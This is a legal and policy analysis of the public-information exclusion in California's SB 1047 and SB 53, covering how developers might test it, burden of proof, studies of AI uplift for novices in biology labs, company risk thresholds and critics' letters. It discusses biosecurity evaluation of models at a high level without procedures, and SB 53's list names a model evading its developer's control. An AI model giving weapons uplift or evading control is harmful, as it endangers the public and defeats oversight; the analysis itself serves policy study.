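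A developer could have tested for the exclusion by having biologists pick out, say, 200 statements from the model's answers that would help an attacker. It would then have given the matching questions, without the answers, to five people with no scientific training, who could use search engines, libraries and small chatbots. If each of them had a 70 percent chance of finding an accessible statement, all five would miss it 0.24 percent of the time. Even if all 200 statements were accessible, the testers would on average miss fewer than one. The developer could then have treated whatever nobody found as not public, and guarded against it.

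The arithmetic assumes that the five people fail independently, which is doubtful, since a badly indexed paper is hard for everyone to find. The test also checks one statement at a time, so it would miss a plan whose parts are all public but which only an expert could put together. It would also leave the developer with a short list of dangerous facts that are hard to find elsewhere. The bill did not require the developer to publish its test records, and it allowed the developer to redact its published protocol to protect public safety.

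### The burden of proof

In a lawsuit, the Attorney General would have had to prove that the developer violated the bill. Section 500 of California's Evidence Code requires each party to prove the facts essential to its claim or defence. In most civil cases, this means showing that those facts are more likely true than not. Courts usually expect a party that relies on an exception to prove that it applies. In *Simpson Strong-Tie v. Gore* (2010), for example, the California Supreme Court put the burden on a company relying on an exemption in a statute.

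Under that rule, the developer would have had to show that the information was public. A developer could have objected that the exclusion is part of the definition of critical harm rather than an exception to it, so the Attorney General would have had to prove a risk of harm that did not come from public information. California trade secret law offers some support for this argument. Under the model statute that most other states follow, information is a trade secret only if it is not "readily ascertainable" by proper means. California left those words out of its definition, and its courts treat the claim that a secret was easy to obtain as a defence. A developer could have argued that the legislature keeps something out of a definition when it wants it to be a defence.

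The official comment on section 500, however, supports placing the burden on the developer. It lists what courts consider in assigning the burden, including which party knows more about the fact and which can more easily get the evidence. A developer could prove that something is public by producing one web page, while the Attorney General could prove that it is not public only by showing that a thorough search had failed. The developer would also have had its own test records and known what was in its training data. A court told to construe the bill liberally would probably have made the developer prove that the exclusion applied.

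The burden of proof matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced. In practice, the Attorney General's experts would have presented the model's dangerous answer, the developer's experts would have produced papers and web pages, and the two sides would have argued about whether an ordinary person could have found and used them.

A developer or court would first have needed to know what the model told the attacker. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers may have a record of the conversation. If the attacker ran an open model on a private computer, the only copy may be on a disk that the attacker destroyed. Investigators could put likely questions to the same model, but a chatbot does not give the same answer every time. If the crucial fact appears in 3 of 100 attempts, the model could have supplied it, but that is far from proof that it did. The bill required developers to take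 reasonable care to ensure that critical harms could be traced to their models, but it did not require them to keep conversations.

### Which date counts

The exclusion applies if the information "is" accessible, but the bill does not specify the date on which accessibility is judged. Possible dates include the day the developer released the model, the day the model gave the answer, the day of the attack and the day of the trial.

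A court could not sensibly use the day of the trial to decide whether information was publicly accessible. After an attack that killed thousands of people, journalists and scientists would explain how the attacker did it, and the information might well be public by then. If the exclusion covered that information, the worst attacks would be the most likely to fall outside the definition of critical harm.

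For the duties before release, the sensible date is the release itself, because a developer can judge whether a release is unreasonably risky only from what it knows or ought to know at the time. For deciding whether a past harm was a critical harm, the day the model gave the answer fits the text best, because the exclusion concerns information that a model "outputs". The choice of date would have mattered whenever information moved in or out of public view, as these cases show.

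| What happened to the information | Duties at release | Was the later harm a critical harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret at release, published before the model's answer | Developer had to guard against it | No |
| Public at release, withdrawn before the model's answer | Developer did not have to guard against it | Yes, if it was no longer accessible |
| Secret until after the answer, published before the attack | Developer had to guard against it | Yes, but no if the day of the attack counts |

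In the first case the developer might still have paid a penalty, because a violation that caused a single death was enough, even without a critical harm. If the company carelessly released the model in January, a journal published the same method in June, and someone used the model's answer to kill in September, the January release would still have been unlawful.

In the second case, the developer did nothing wrong in January, but its model is now dangerous. The bill partly addressed this by requiring developers to re-evaluate their models' capabilities and safeguards every year. A company could have responded by blocking the topic in its own chatbot, but it could not have recalled weights it had already released.

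### The studies of January 2024

While the legislature was considering SB 1047, the main evidence about a public baseline came from two experiments on planning and research, without laboratory work. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND, a research institute, had 12 three-person teams plan an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two chatbots. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Expert judges scored the plans from 1 to 9. Plans made with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judges found none of the plans satisfactory.

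OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, half of whom could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the average score with GPT-4 was 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects. OpenAI also did not settle how large an increase would matter.

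Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that OpenAI had tested whether people could find information, not whether they could make anything with it. This is a fair criticism of the study as a forecast of attacks, but the same limit makes the study more relevant to the exclusion, which is about access to information.

Even so, both studies compared how well people did, while the exclusion depends on where the information could be found. Mouton and colleagues came closest to testing this when they reviewed the chat logs and found that the chatbots' troubling answers "generally mirror information readily available on the internet". Their baseline was also narrower than the bill's, because the teams could not use printed material or sources in other languages, and a library book is plainly a public source.

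### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, run in the summer of 2025, after Newsom's veto. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The internet-only group could read online forums but not post questions, and the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of for this group, including the AI summaries in search engines.

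The participants came to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received goals but no instructions or training in the techniques, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

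The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the stand-in virus.

| Result | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

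The groups in the first row differ by one person. The group with AI did better on the cell-growing task, but the gap was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across all the tasks. AI was less useful for assembling DNA, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

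The trial had too few successes to support firm conclusions. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they estimated only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the main result, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate of AI users ranged from about a quarter of the others' rate to 2.6 times that rate. After the trial, they combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

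A trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 percent as a statistically significant result on the researchers' one-sided test. That is more than three times as many people as they recruited.

### What a null result can show about the exclusion

A developer defending itself under SB 1047 might have cited a trial like this to show that its model gave people only what they could already get online. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. That bears mainly on whether a model materially enabled a harm, and does not show whether the information was public.

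A model might reveal something that appears in no public source, and the novices might fail anyway because their cells kept dying. The trial would show no difference, but the exclusion would not apply, and an experienced scientist could still use the answer. In the cell-growing task, people who had AI seem to have learned faster, yet the information was surely public, since growing human cells is a standard technique with many published instructions and videos. A positive result of this kind is compatible with the exclusion.

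The five people who succeeded with the internet alone are more useful evidence. They show that a person with little training could find enough public information to finish the core tasks in a laboratory where someone else had supplied the equipment and materials. Their success does not settle whether the information was "reasonably" accessible to an ordinary person, since the other 71 people in the group did not finish the tasks. Some of them may have found the right instructions and carried them out badly, while others may never have found them. Completion rates alone cannot separate those two kinds of failure, and the bill did not set the share of people who must succeed.

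The internet-only group also did not match the bill's baseline. The bill counted models below its thresholds as public sources, so a proper control group would have had small chatbots as well. Blocking all AI lowers the baseline and tends to exaggerate what a covered model adds. The participants were also not representative of the public, since about four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields.

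Written tests gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on difficult biology questions and computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat biologists working without AI on three of the four question sets that biologists had also answered.

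The written questions are closer to what the exclusion is about, because answering them requires information and understanding but no laboratory skill. If novices with a search engine and plenty of time usually cannot reach an answer, it is hard to call the answer accessible in the sense that requires comprehension, though it may still be accessible in the sense that anyone can download the paper that contains it. The study was small, with ten people doing all the written questions, and its control group had no small chatbots either. Some participants found questions from two of the sets posted online in full, so the researchers stopped using one set early and asked people not to look at the answers to the other. A developer testing its model for a court would face the same problem, because published test questions become part of the public baseline.

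### The thresholds developers use in 2026

AI companies now make comparisons like these under their own policies, and they generally measure how much the model helps, with no separate rule for public information. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its commitments for managing catastrophic risk, has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, notes on the policy, a model crosses the threshold for known weapons, called CB-1, if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. According to the notes, Anthropic thought its model Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold.

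In CB-1, "known" describes the weapon, and the information about it may be public or secret. A model that teaches textbook methods could therefore cross CB-1 even if SB 1047 would have excluded every harm resulting from its answers. Anthropic also specifies a user with a science degree, which resolves one of the bill's ambiguities, because such a person can read some papers that an ordinary person cannot.

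The threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, concerns much more capable attackers. Its earlier wording referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks company policies. Anthropic revised the wording in version 3.3 of the policy, effective May 26, 2026. A model now must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, though on its face the new wording is harder to meet. Six weeks later, the company replaced version 3.3 with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which also provides for risk reports and outside review of them.

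Anthropic said in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Well-resourced attackers are not ordinary persons, so a developer could not have relied on the exclusion just because such attackers could have found the same information themselves. Its better defence would have been to dispute causation, since the attackers might not have needed the model.

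Trials of novices cannot test that defence. In a post on lessons from the laboratory trial, METR (2026) argued that trials with teams of experts would be substantially harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when the task is to invent something new, and the research needs closer oversight because it could be misused.

Companies also have not agreed on how large an effect should worry them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reported forecasters' answers to a related question. They expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. So they expected risk to rise much less than novices' skill. This is a forecast, not a measurement, but SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" standard would have required a similar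 judgment.

### Whether anyone could have applied it

The first argument that the exclusion was unworkable is that testing took too long. METR reported that the laboratory trial required a team of four for over a year, while companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four new leading models appeared while the trial was running. Developers could once have relied on a quicker written test, because a model that scored below biologists was unlikely to give an attacker any special information. But by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialties.

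The law's uncertainty would have added to the practical difficulty. A developer would not have known who counted as an ordinary person, how long that person would search, how reliable a small chatbot had to be, or which date applied. Two careful companies could have tested the same model honestly and reached opposite conclusions. After a disaster, a prosecutor could have picked the stricter baseline, and any gap in the developer's testing would have looked careless.

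Supporters of such a test could answer that courts regularly judge what hypothetical people could have learned or worked out. In patent law, judges decide whether an invention would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, given what was public on a particular date. Trade secret cases can depend on whether a competitor could easily have learned the information by proper means. In both, each side calls experts and produces documents, and the court decides which side is more convincing, without requiring a controlled experiment.

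The patent comparison is useful for the method, but patent law has advantages that SB 1047 lacked. An inventor writes down exactly what is new, the law sets the date at which obviousness is judged, and the documents are mostly harmless to discuss in open court. In a weapons case, the evidence that a fact was hard to find would include the fact itself, which could be dangerous to disclose. Patent trials about obviousness show that courts can decide such questions, but the trials are slow, expensive and unpredictable, so they are weaker evidence that developers could have known the answer in advance.

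Developers could probably have afforded such trials. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, less than 2 percent of the $100 million that a new model's computing had to cost before the bill covered the model. Most of the trial's cost was fixed, so testing another model would have added little, and companies could have shared the expense. METR proposed running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies do before each release. A developer that took part in shared trials and ran its own tests in between would have had a good argument that it had taken reasonable care, even if its estimate turned out to be wrong.

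Even without the exclusion, the bill would have required a baseline, because "materially enabled" requires a comparison with what an attacker could have done otherwise. That comparison causes most of the trouble with small samples and expert attackers. The exclusion adds a narrower question about sources, which is often easier to answer. For example, a developer could use a screenshot to show that a fact appears on the first page of search results, without running a study of 153 novices.

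Before release, a developer would never have had to use the exclusion, because it could only reduce the developer's duties. A company that was unsure whether something was public could have made its chatbot refuse to discuss it. Some legitimate users would have gone without an answer, but the company would not have had to measure the baseline.

That option was largely closed to developers of open models, because users who have the weights can remove a model's refusals. For these developers, the exclusion might have determined whether they could lawfully release a model at all, so they would have had to get the baseline right before release. METR's proposal for trials twice a year also suits them badly, because it assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards when a later trial finds a problem. METR acknowledged that this fails for irreversible releases.

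## Whether the exclusion changed critics' minds

The exclusion for public information entered SB 1047 on June 20, 2024, more than three months before the veto, so critics who had objected that chatbots only repeat what is already public had time to respond to it. In seven letters and alerts that they sent between August 2 and September 6, the bill's organised opponents did not mention the exclusion or raise the objection in its usual form.

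Critics who did not mention the exclusion may have been satisfied with it or unaware of it, or public information may never have been their main concern.

### Complaints that did not change

The objection appeared mostly in online arguments. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi welcomed the June 5 change to the bill's baseline and asked at the end which critics would now change their minds. In the comments, a reader worried about another edit in the same set, which added "necessary mental state" to the category for crimes a model commits by itself. The reader imagined someone using an AI "in place of Google" to learn how to commit a crime. People don't usually blame whoever supplies such basic information, the reader wrote, but after a mass shooting someone might argue that the AI should have guessed the user's motives. The June 20 exclusion would have addressed most of this worry, because harm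 from facts anyone could look up no longer counted.

Organisations argued differently, and their arguments hardly changed. In the spring, Chamber of Progress told the Senate that the bill dealt with "imagined threats". After the Assembly passed the bill in late August, Todd O'Boyle, the group's senior tech policy director, complained of laws "based on science fiction fantasies" in the group's *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*.

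The state chamber of commerce was just as consistent. On September 6, CalChamber (2024) and 13 other organisations asked Governor Newsom for a veto and repeated the chamber's spring complaint that the bill overlooked dangerous small models. They dismissed the amendments as addressing "issues at the edges of the bill" and gave the removal of the perjury penalty as an example. Two weeks earlier, in CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), the coalition had acknowledged a change to the timing of duties around training. It had therefore followed the amendments closely enough to name two of them, but neither was the exclusion.

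### Liability for what other people do

Critics complained most often that the bill would hold developers responsible for other people's crimes. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made this complaint on August 2 in a reply to Wiener's July 1 letter. The firm disputed seven of his claims, about startups, criminal penalties, civil liability, the state's economy, vague wording, the shutdown requirement and open models. None of the seven concerned public information, which suggests that Wiener had not relied on the exclusion either.

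Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that federal law already makes it a crime to create biological weapons or weapons of mass destruction, and argued that a further law aimed at AI would therefore bring "little marginal benefit". The researchers who studied marginal risk had compared a model with the internet, but the firm was comparing the bill with existing law. Its point would hold even if a model revealed something new, because using that information to make a weapon would still be a crime. The reply is that criminal law punishes the attacker, usually afterwards, and gives the developer no reason to test a model first.

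The firm's complaint about vagueness is the best evidence that it paid little attention to the exclusion. Its chief legal officer criticised the definition of "reasonable assurance" and listed undefined terms such as "outputs", "influence" and "environments". The exclusion then covered information that was "otherwise publicly accessible", which the bill also left undefined and which would have supported the argument better than most of those examples. The firm also attacked at length the requirement that an executive certify, under penalty of perjury, which critical harms a model might reasonably cause or enable, and the exclusion helped to determine which harms those were. The firm cited five other parts of the definitions section, which contained the exclusion, so its lawyers probably had the clause in front of them and saw no use for it.

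The exclusion partly addressed an example from CalChamber's coalition. The coalition wrote that someone else might fine-tune a model on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear data that the original developer had never used, and that the developer would be liable for the result. It compared this to holding an engine's designer responsible for any dangerous car that someone later builds around the engine.

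If the stranger's data consisted of manuals that anyone can get and follow, and the altered model only repeated them, the resulting harm would not have been a critical harm, because by late August the exclusion covered the output of altered copies as well as the original's. If the data came from a secret laboratory, the exclusion would not have applied, and the developer would have had to show that its own work had not materially enabled the attack or that it had taken reasonable care. The coalition discussed none of this and wrote that developers would be "automatically liable". This was wrong in both cases.

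It also claimed that the definition of critical harm was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns, in which a program sends fraudulent emails. A campaign that a model ran largely by itself could have counted, but only if it caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The exclusion covered only information, so it would not have applied to such a campaign.

On August 30, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association argued that developers would have to "anticipate and mitigate every way that their models could be misused" (SIIA, 2024). That overstated the duty, which covered only critical harms. The exclusion narrowed the duty further, since a developer could ignore misuse that depended on easily found information. But the associations also argued that there were no standards for measuring the risk of misuse, and the exclusion made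 that problem slightly worse by giving developers one more thing to measure.

Eight groups, including NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and the R Street Institute, sent Newsom a joint letter, which R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) dates to August 27. They accepted that the bill's supporters had adopted amendments in good faith, but said the amendments could not fix the bill's basic fault of regulating how companies develop models and not how people misuse them. NetChoice (2024) and its allies called the weapons harms "entirely theoretical". They quoted the first category of critical harm word for word, and the exclusion comes a few paragraphs later in the same definition.

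They also came closest to the idea that chatbots only repeat things. They quoted research as concluding that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so pose no existential threat. Even if that is right, it has little bearing on weapons. A model can explain a technique from its training data without acquiring new skills, and a biological attack could kill thousands of people without threatening humanity's existence.

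### Thin evidence, open models and federal authority

In a letter to Wiener on August 7, Representative Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. She cited the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, the research most closely connected to the public-information objection, but only to show that the evidence was thin, and not for its point that information about pathogens is already online. She also complained that the bill relied on standards that did not exist yet and would discourage companies from releasing open models.

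On August 15, eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, urged Newsom to veto the bill. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this a rare move. They wrote that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), and that the bill focused on extreme scenarios. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in a statement that Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reproduces. She referred readers to Lofgren and the other House members for reasons.

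The Appropriations Committee approved its amendments on the day of the House members' letter, and Lofgren responded to them on August 19. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly that Wiener had made "great improvements" and praised public reporting in particular, but they still opposed the bill. They argued that the country should stop people from making weapons with the help of AI by adopting federal rules on the physical tools needed. They added that California could not stop someone in another state from releasing an open model that Californians would then download.

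The case for controlling physical tools is a form of the skills argument, which the exclusion could not address. The point about other states concerns enforcement, and it was weaker than it looked because Wiener had already told Lofgren that the duties would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it trained the model. A company with no business there could have ignored the bill, but few companies able to spend $100 million on a training run would give up doing business in the state.

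Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, focused her criticism on open models and universities. CalChamber publicised her essay on August 9, more than six weeks after the exclusion was added to the bill. In it, she warned that the shutdown requirement, which critics called a "kill switch", would hold back students and researchers who already had far less computing power than the large companies. Brookings reported that she also expected "budding coders and entrepreneurs" to suffer from having to predict every possible use of a model.

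Meta is an especially useful case because Mark Zuckerberg had made the best-known version of the public-information objection. That summer, the company wrote to lawmakers to complain that the bill would endanger open models, rely on standards that did not exist and add to a patchwork of regulation. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued that governments should regulate applications and not the underlying technology. Jeremy Howard had taken the same position in April, before the exclusion existed.

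OpenAI had its own data on the subject from a January experiment comparing GPT-4 with the internet. But its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in an August 21 letter to Wiener that only a "clear federal framework" would keep the United States ahead of China and that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*.

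The table compares the letters and alerts by the point at which each came nearest to the public-information objection.

| Critic | Nearest point to the objection | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, August 2 | Making biological weapons is already a crime | Liability, vague wording, burdens on startups and open models |
| Lofgren, August 7 | There is little evidence of mass-casualty harm | Missing standards, thin evidence, open models |
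| Lofgren and Eshoo, August 19 | Government should control the physical tools | Thin evidence, open models, federal authority |
| CalChamber, August 23, and CalChamber, September 6 | A stranger may add weapons data to a model | Liability for other people's misuse |
| NetChoice and others, August 27 | Models cannot acquire new skills | Regulating development and not misuse |
| SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association, August 30 | None | Unforeseeable misuse, missing standards, federal authority |

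Anthropic changed its position, writing to Newsom on August 21 that the amended bill was much better and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this. Anthropic had not requested anything on public information in July, so its change of position is no evidence that the exclusion persuaded anyone. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that some of the August changes might make the bill more likely to pass. The newspaper connected his remark to the removal of the planned regulator.

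### How supporters used it

Supporters could have used the exclusion to answer several of these complaints, but they rarely did. In his August 11 reply to Lofgren, Wiener (2024) defended the weapons provisions by arguing that the risk was real. He cited reports that the best models were quickly approaching dangerous ability in biology, and quoted the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected that models would soon be able to create novel pathogens and said that "today we cannot defend against those things".

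A novel pathogen is a good example of a harm that the exclusion doesn't cover, since no public source describes it. But Wiener didn't contrast it with the harms that the bill excluded. He could have told Lofgren that the bill already left out harms from the kind of public information that Kapoor and colleagues described, so her evidence counted against a broader bill than his. Instead he wrote that the bill "addresses hazardous capabilities", a term that the Assembly had removed seven weeks earlier. He also made the bill sound stricter than it was by saying that developers had to test for the capability to cause catastrophic harm.

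Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, answered the House Democrats and Pelosi later in August. Gandhi argued in *Setting the Record Straight* that waiting for perfect knowledge of the risks made no sense and that the bill did not require developers to follow federal testing guidance. He also wrote that AI systems had "already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons". He didn't explain how that assistance compared with what a search engine provides, although the exclusion would have required a developer to make that comparison. Readers who knew about the January experiments would have had good reason to doubt the claim.

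thezvi did use the exclusion, and he overstated it in two ways. His thezvi guide listed it among the changes that the Appropriations Committee made in August, with the summary "Harms that could have been caused by publicly available information are exempt". Someone who read only that summary would think that developers had won a concession in August, when the amendment had in fact narrowed an exemption dating from June. The summary also leaves out the ordinary person, so it seems to cover even papers that only specialists can follow. The guide quotes the full clause further down, so a patient reader could have corrected the impression.

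He overstated the exclusion again in his reply to people who feared that the bill would end open-source AI. He wrote that a harm counts only if it is "something the hacker could not have done anyway using other means", and that Meta "does not have a problem" if it could not stop people from misusing its model but they could have done the same damage another way. His version combines the exclusion with the requirement that the model materially enabled the harm, and is more generous to developers than either.

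Suppose a model writes attack software in an hour, and a criminal programmer would have charged $300,000 to write equally good software in several months. In theory, the attacker could have hired the programmer instead. The exclusion would not clearly apply, because the attacker used the model to write the software, not just to get information. If the attacker could not have raised $300,000, the attack depended on the model, and the harm could count. thezvi's rule is right only if "could not have done anyway" refers to what that attacker could realistically have done, which he did not specify.

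Brookings published its article on misrepresentations of the bill on September 27, two days before the veto. It covers four of the most significant, which concerned the required level of confidence in safety, the penalty for perjury, the shutdown requirement and the size of the companies affected. It doesn't mention the public-information objection or the exclusion. The objection may have been too minor by then to make the list, but its absence is weak evidence of that because the article covers only four examples.

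### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because it selected models by their cost and computing power. He wrote in his veto message that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove at least as dangerous as those the bill covered. He also objected that the bill would apply strict rules to a large model regardless of where people use it, even for basic tasks. He wanted regulation based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

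Newsom disagreed with critics who thought there was no problem to solve and with those who thought California had no role in it. He also wrote that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He therefore disagreed with Chamber of Progress on whether the danger was real and with Lofgren on federal authority, although Lofgren praised the veto. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she repeated that the federal government should handle the issue and that any framework should rest on "empirical data". In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of large corporations.

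Newsom did not cite the exclusion or the public-information objection as a reason for his veto. His complaint about basic tasks comes closest. Repeating a textbook is a basic task. The exclusion would have spared a developer from guarding against harm from it, but the developer of a large model would still have had to write a protocol, test the model and pay for audits.

The exclusion strengthened Newsom's complaint about small models, because it let large developers treat those models as public sources. He did not use this to argue that the bill gave a false sense of security, and neither did CalChamber, which had been warning about small models since the spring.

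### Satisfied, unaware or never much concerned

If the exclusion had satisfied these critics, some of them would probably have mentioned it when they listed the bill's improvements. Lofgren and Eshoo praised the reporting rules and the whistleblower protections, and CalChamber acknowledged the end of the perjury penalty, but none of them credited the exclusion. The exclusion also can't explain why they didn't raise the objection, because the opposition letters in the Senate committee's April analysis, which came before the exclusion, didn't raise it either.

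The exclusion also would not have given someone who fully accepted the availability argument a reason to support the bill. If a model's output about weapons never adds to the danger, the weapons provisions do no good. thezvi reported that a prediction market, which he described as very lightly traded, gave an 81 percent chance that an audit would be available for less than $500,000. That price is under half a percent of the minimum training cost, but a critic who expects no benefit would still call it a waste. thezvi considered disbelief in catastrophic harm from future AI one of the few good reasons to oppose the bill.

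Some critics may never have noticed the exclusion. thezvi mentioned an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were confident that the government could not lower the $100 million threshold. If most people were unsure about the bill's best-known number, few of them are likely to have known about one clause in a definition. This probably explains much of the continuing confusion online. It doesn't explain the organisations' criticism well, because their lawyers and staff had studied the text. Andreessen Horowitz cited the neighbouring definitions, the NetChoice coalition quoted the definition of critical harm itself, and Lofgren and Eshoo attached a staff memo on the August amendments to their letter. Any one of them could have missed the clause, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

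For the organisations, the record best supports the third explanation, that public information was never their main objection. They worried about liability for what strangers do, the future of open models, the lack of standards, limited evidence and the role of the states, and raised these concerns whether or not the bill had an exclusion. Open-model developers had the most to gain from the clause, but Li and Meta focused on whether companies would still release such models.

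Letters to a governor don't include everything their writers believe. A lobbyist who held the public-information objection might have left it out after June because Wiener could have answered it by pointing to the exclusion. In that case, the exclusion would have stopped the lobbyist from using the argument without ending their opposition to the bill. The April letters make this less likely for the trade associations. It remains a real possibility for Meta, whose chief executive had raised the objection to senators nine months before the exclusion appeared.

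## How California's SB 53 and later laws reworded the exclusion

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Senator Wiener also wrote. SB 53 has an exclusion for public information too, but it is worded differently and matters much less.

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the cost. It replaces critical harm with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the model must also be doing one of three things:

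- providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 1047 also covered models that gave people precise instructions for cyberattacks, but SB 53 does not. Under SB 53, an exclusion for information therefore matters almost entirely for weapons.

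### The two clauses compared

The table sets the clause in SB 1047's final text, as AGORA reproduces it, beside the one in SB 53.

| Part of the clause | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What it removes | Harms "caused or materially enabled" by the information | A "foreseeable and material risk" from the information |
| Whose output | A covered model or covered model derivative | A frontier model |
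| How available | "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible" | "otherwise publicly accessible" |
| To whom | "by an ordinary person" | Not specified |
| In what form | Not specified | "in a substantially similar form" |
| From where | "sources other than a covered model or covered model derivative" | "a source other than a foundation model" |

Removing "reasonably" and "by an ordinary person" restores the test of access from the June 2024 version of SB 1047. A developer no longer has to decide how hard an ordinary person would search or how much science that person knows. A document that only specialists can understand now counts as public if anyone may read it. A document in a distant archive probably counts too, because only the word "reasonably" had clearly raised the question of trouble and expense.

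The user's skill still matters under SB 53, but now through the requirement that a model provide "expert-level assistance" to create a weapons risk. Help that an ordinary person could easily have managed without is unlikely to meet that requirement. Even without an exclusion, SB 53 would probably not cover a weapons recipe that is easy to find online, the standard example of what SB 1047 excluded.

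#### "Substantially similar form"

SB 53 does not define "form". In copyright law, courts use "substantial similarity" to decide whether someone has copied a protected work, comparing the works' expression rather than their facts. That approach would make SB 53's exclusion nearly useless, because a chatbot puts almost every answer in new words. It makes more sense to consider whether the public source would give a reader about the same help.

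For example, a chatbot's paragraph on how pins set in a lock has much the same form as a paragraph in a lock-picking manual, even if they share no sentences. If the chatbot combines six manuals into a twenty-step lesson for one particular lock, the lesson does not have the same form as any of them.

The new words therefore largely settle whether a combination of public facts is itself public, which SB 1047 left open. Under SB 53 it usually is not, unless someone has published a similar combination. The change from "sources" to "a source" supports the same reading, but only weakly, because California's codes generally treat the singular as including the plural.

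It remains unclear how similar a model's output must be to public information for the exclusion to apply. Suppose a published protocol has twelve steps, and a model gives the same twelve but adds a warning about the step where beginners usually fail. Nearly all of the text is the same, but if the warning determines whether a beginner succeeds, a court that considered practical help would have to treat at least the warning as new.

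#### No chatbot counts as a public source

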